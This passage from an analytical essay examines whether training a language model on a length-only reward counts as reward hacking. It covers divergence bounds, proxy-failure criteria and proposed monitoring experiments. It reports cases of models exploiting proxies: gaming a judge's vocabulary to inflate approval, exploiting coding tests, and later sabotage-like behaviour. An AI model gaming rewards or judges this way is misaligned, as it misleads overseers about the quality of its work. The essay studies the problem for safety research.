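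where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations before training. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of how many times more probable training made each output, minus one.

In the earlier example, the untrained model writes 100, 150, 200 or 250 tokens equally often, and raw length, the proxy, has a correlation of 0.98 with quality. If training makes the model always write its usual 250-token answer, that answer becomes four times as probable, so $\chi^2$ is 3. The bound then guarantees that quality rises by at least 1.5 points, and the actual rise is 1.6. If training instead leads to answers of 600 tokens, which the untrained model never wrote, the divergence is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee, and quality falls by 7.1 points.

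But a correlation that vanishes during training doesn't prove harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a proxy that equals the true value plus an error, where the value and the error both follow bell curves. Among outputs with ever higher proxy scores, the correlation between the proxy and the true value falls to zero, but the average true value can keep rising. Experimenters should therefore measure quality directly.

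The bound also suggests an alternative to finding a better proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true one. If a designer knows only that longer answers have tended to be better, length would be one plausible reward among many.

### Whether a length-only run counts as reward hacking

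Whether a model trained on a length reward is reward hacking depends on the definition of reward hacking and on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted only a certain length, there is nothing to hack, so the table assumes that they also wanted good summaries.

| Criterion | When it is met | The 500-token and 100-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Length and quality rank two possible policies in opposite order | Met, but this concerns the rewards and not the outcome |
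| Correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Outputs nearer the target were better before training, and quality then fell below the untrained model's | Unknown, because nobody measured quality |
| Overoptimization during training | The length reward rises while quality falls | Unknown for the same reason |

The last criterion comes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which adds that an exploit can also raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged. In one production system, a prompt change raised a judge's approval of the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favored, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't improve.

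The judge's score rose and quality didn't, which misled people because they took the judge's approval as evidence of quality. Numerically, this looks the same as indifference to quality. But nobody would read an average of 503 tokens as evidence that summaries are good. A length-only run with unchanged quality should therefore not count as reward hacking, unless someone was using length as a sign of quality. If quality falls, the case for calling it reward hacking is stronger, provided that length was a reasonable proxy to begin with.

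### Three readings of the experiments

#### The run is a success

A designer asked for 500 tokens and got an average of 503. The objective was explicit, anyone can check the result, and some applications need text of a certain length. Calling this a proxy failure requires assuming a second objective that the designer never wrote down. Quality also rose in the studies that compared answers before and after length-only training.

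But the prompts asked for summaries, which implies that the content matters, and 500 tokens is too long for a summary of such short posts. The other run also missed its target length by a quarter. These runs shifted the average length, which is a narrower achievement than producing useful text of a requested length.

#### The run is the smallest model of proxy failure

The experiment has a measurable proxy (length), an objective the reward omits (quality) and an optimizer, and two explicit policies show that length and quality conflict. The experimenter can change a single number to move from a comfortable target length to one that is too short. Few other proxies give such direct control over the conflict, and with a small model the experiment takes little compute to repeat.

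This reading lacks evidence of proxy failure. A high length reward shows that optimization worked, but not that quality fell because the reward omitted it. Mukherjee's digits are a poor substitute for that evidence, since they mostly reflect a failure of optimization. The models that got around a word count by reasoning in Chinese come closer, although the error there was in the counter. A series of length targets with quality measured at each one would be a good small model of proxy failure, but a single pair of runs isn't enough yet.

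#### The case is too easy

In the cases that worry safety researchers most, nobody knows where the reward is wrong, and the model's behavior may look good to the people checking it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarizes evidence that models that learn to exploit coding tests can later show broad misalignment and sabotage-like behavior in some evaluations. A model rewarded for length has no test to exploit and no obvious reason to learn such behavior.

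Model size may matter too. The tutorial's model has half a billion parameters. In the environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%. But Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimization in models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so larger models don't always exploit a proxy more.

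Of the three readings, this one most convincingly limits what the experiments imply. Controlling a reward that everyone understands gives little assurance about controlling one whose errors are unknown. But even a length reward has effects that are less obvious than its formula. Average length and accuracy didn't reveal the curt refusals, the missing methods in rewritten code or the medical predictions that became inconsistent. If a monitoring method misses such changes even when experimenters know exactly what the reward measures, it is unlikely to work better for a reward they understand less well.

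### Evidence that would separate the readings

The designer should write down the intended objective before training. Otherwise, it is too easy to call any result a success by deciding afterwards that only length mattered. For summaries, the objective could be the number of main points covered minus the number of false claims.

The most useful comparison would be between a length-only reward and a reward that combines the same length target with quality. Suppose the untrained model's summaries average 150 tokens and score 5. With a target of 75 tokens, the length-only model scores 2.5 and the model with the combined reward scores 3.5. Of the 2.5 points the length-only model lost, at least 1 was avoidable and came from omitting quality from the reward, while up to 1.5 may be unavoidable in a shorter summary. If both models scored 3.5, the loss would come only from the requested length, and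 it would be right to call the length-only reward a success. This split is approximate because a model trained for quality may not produce the best possible summaries.

Repeating this at several targets, with several seeds and measurements throughout training, would show whether quality stays flat, falls immediately or rises before it falls. If the run is a good model of proxy failure, the gap between the two models should grow as optimization gets stronger. A gap that appears early and stays constant would suggest another cause, such as an abrupt change in style at the start of training.

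Testing whether length is too easy a case requires a reward with a flaw unknown to the people monitoring the run. One team could plant an error in a length counter or use a learned reward with a known weakness, while a second team looks for problems using only the logs and sample outputs. The second team should also monitor runs with sound rewards, to measure false alarms, and the test should include models of several sizes. If the second team finds most of the flaws using methods developed on exact counts, the simple experiments are useful practice for harder cases. If it finds them only in small models or only when the output looks strange, length is too easy a test of whether people can detect reward hacking.
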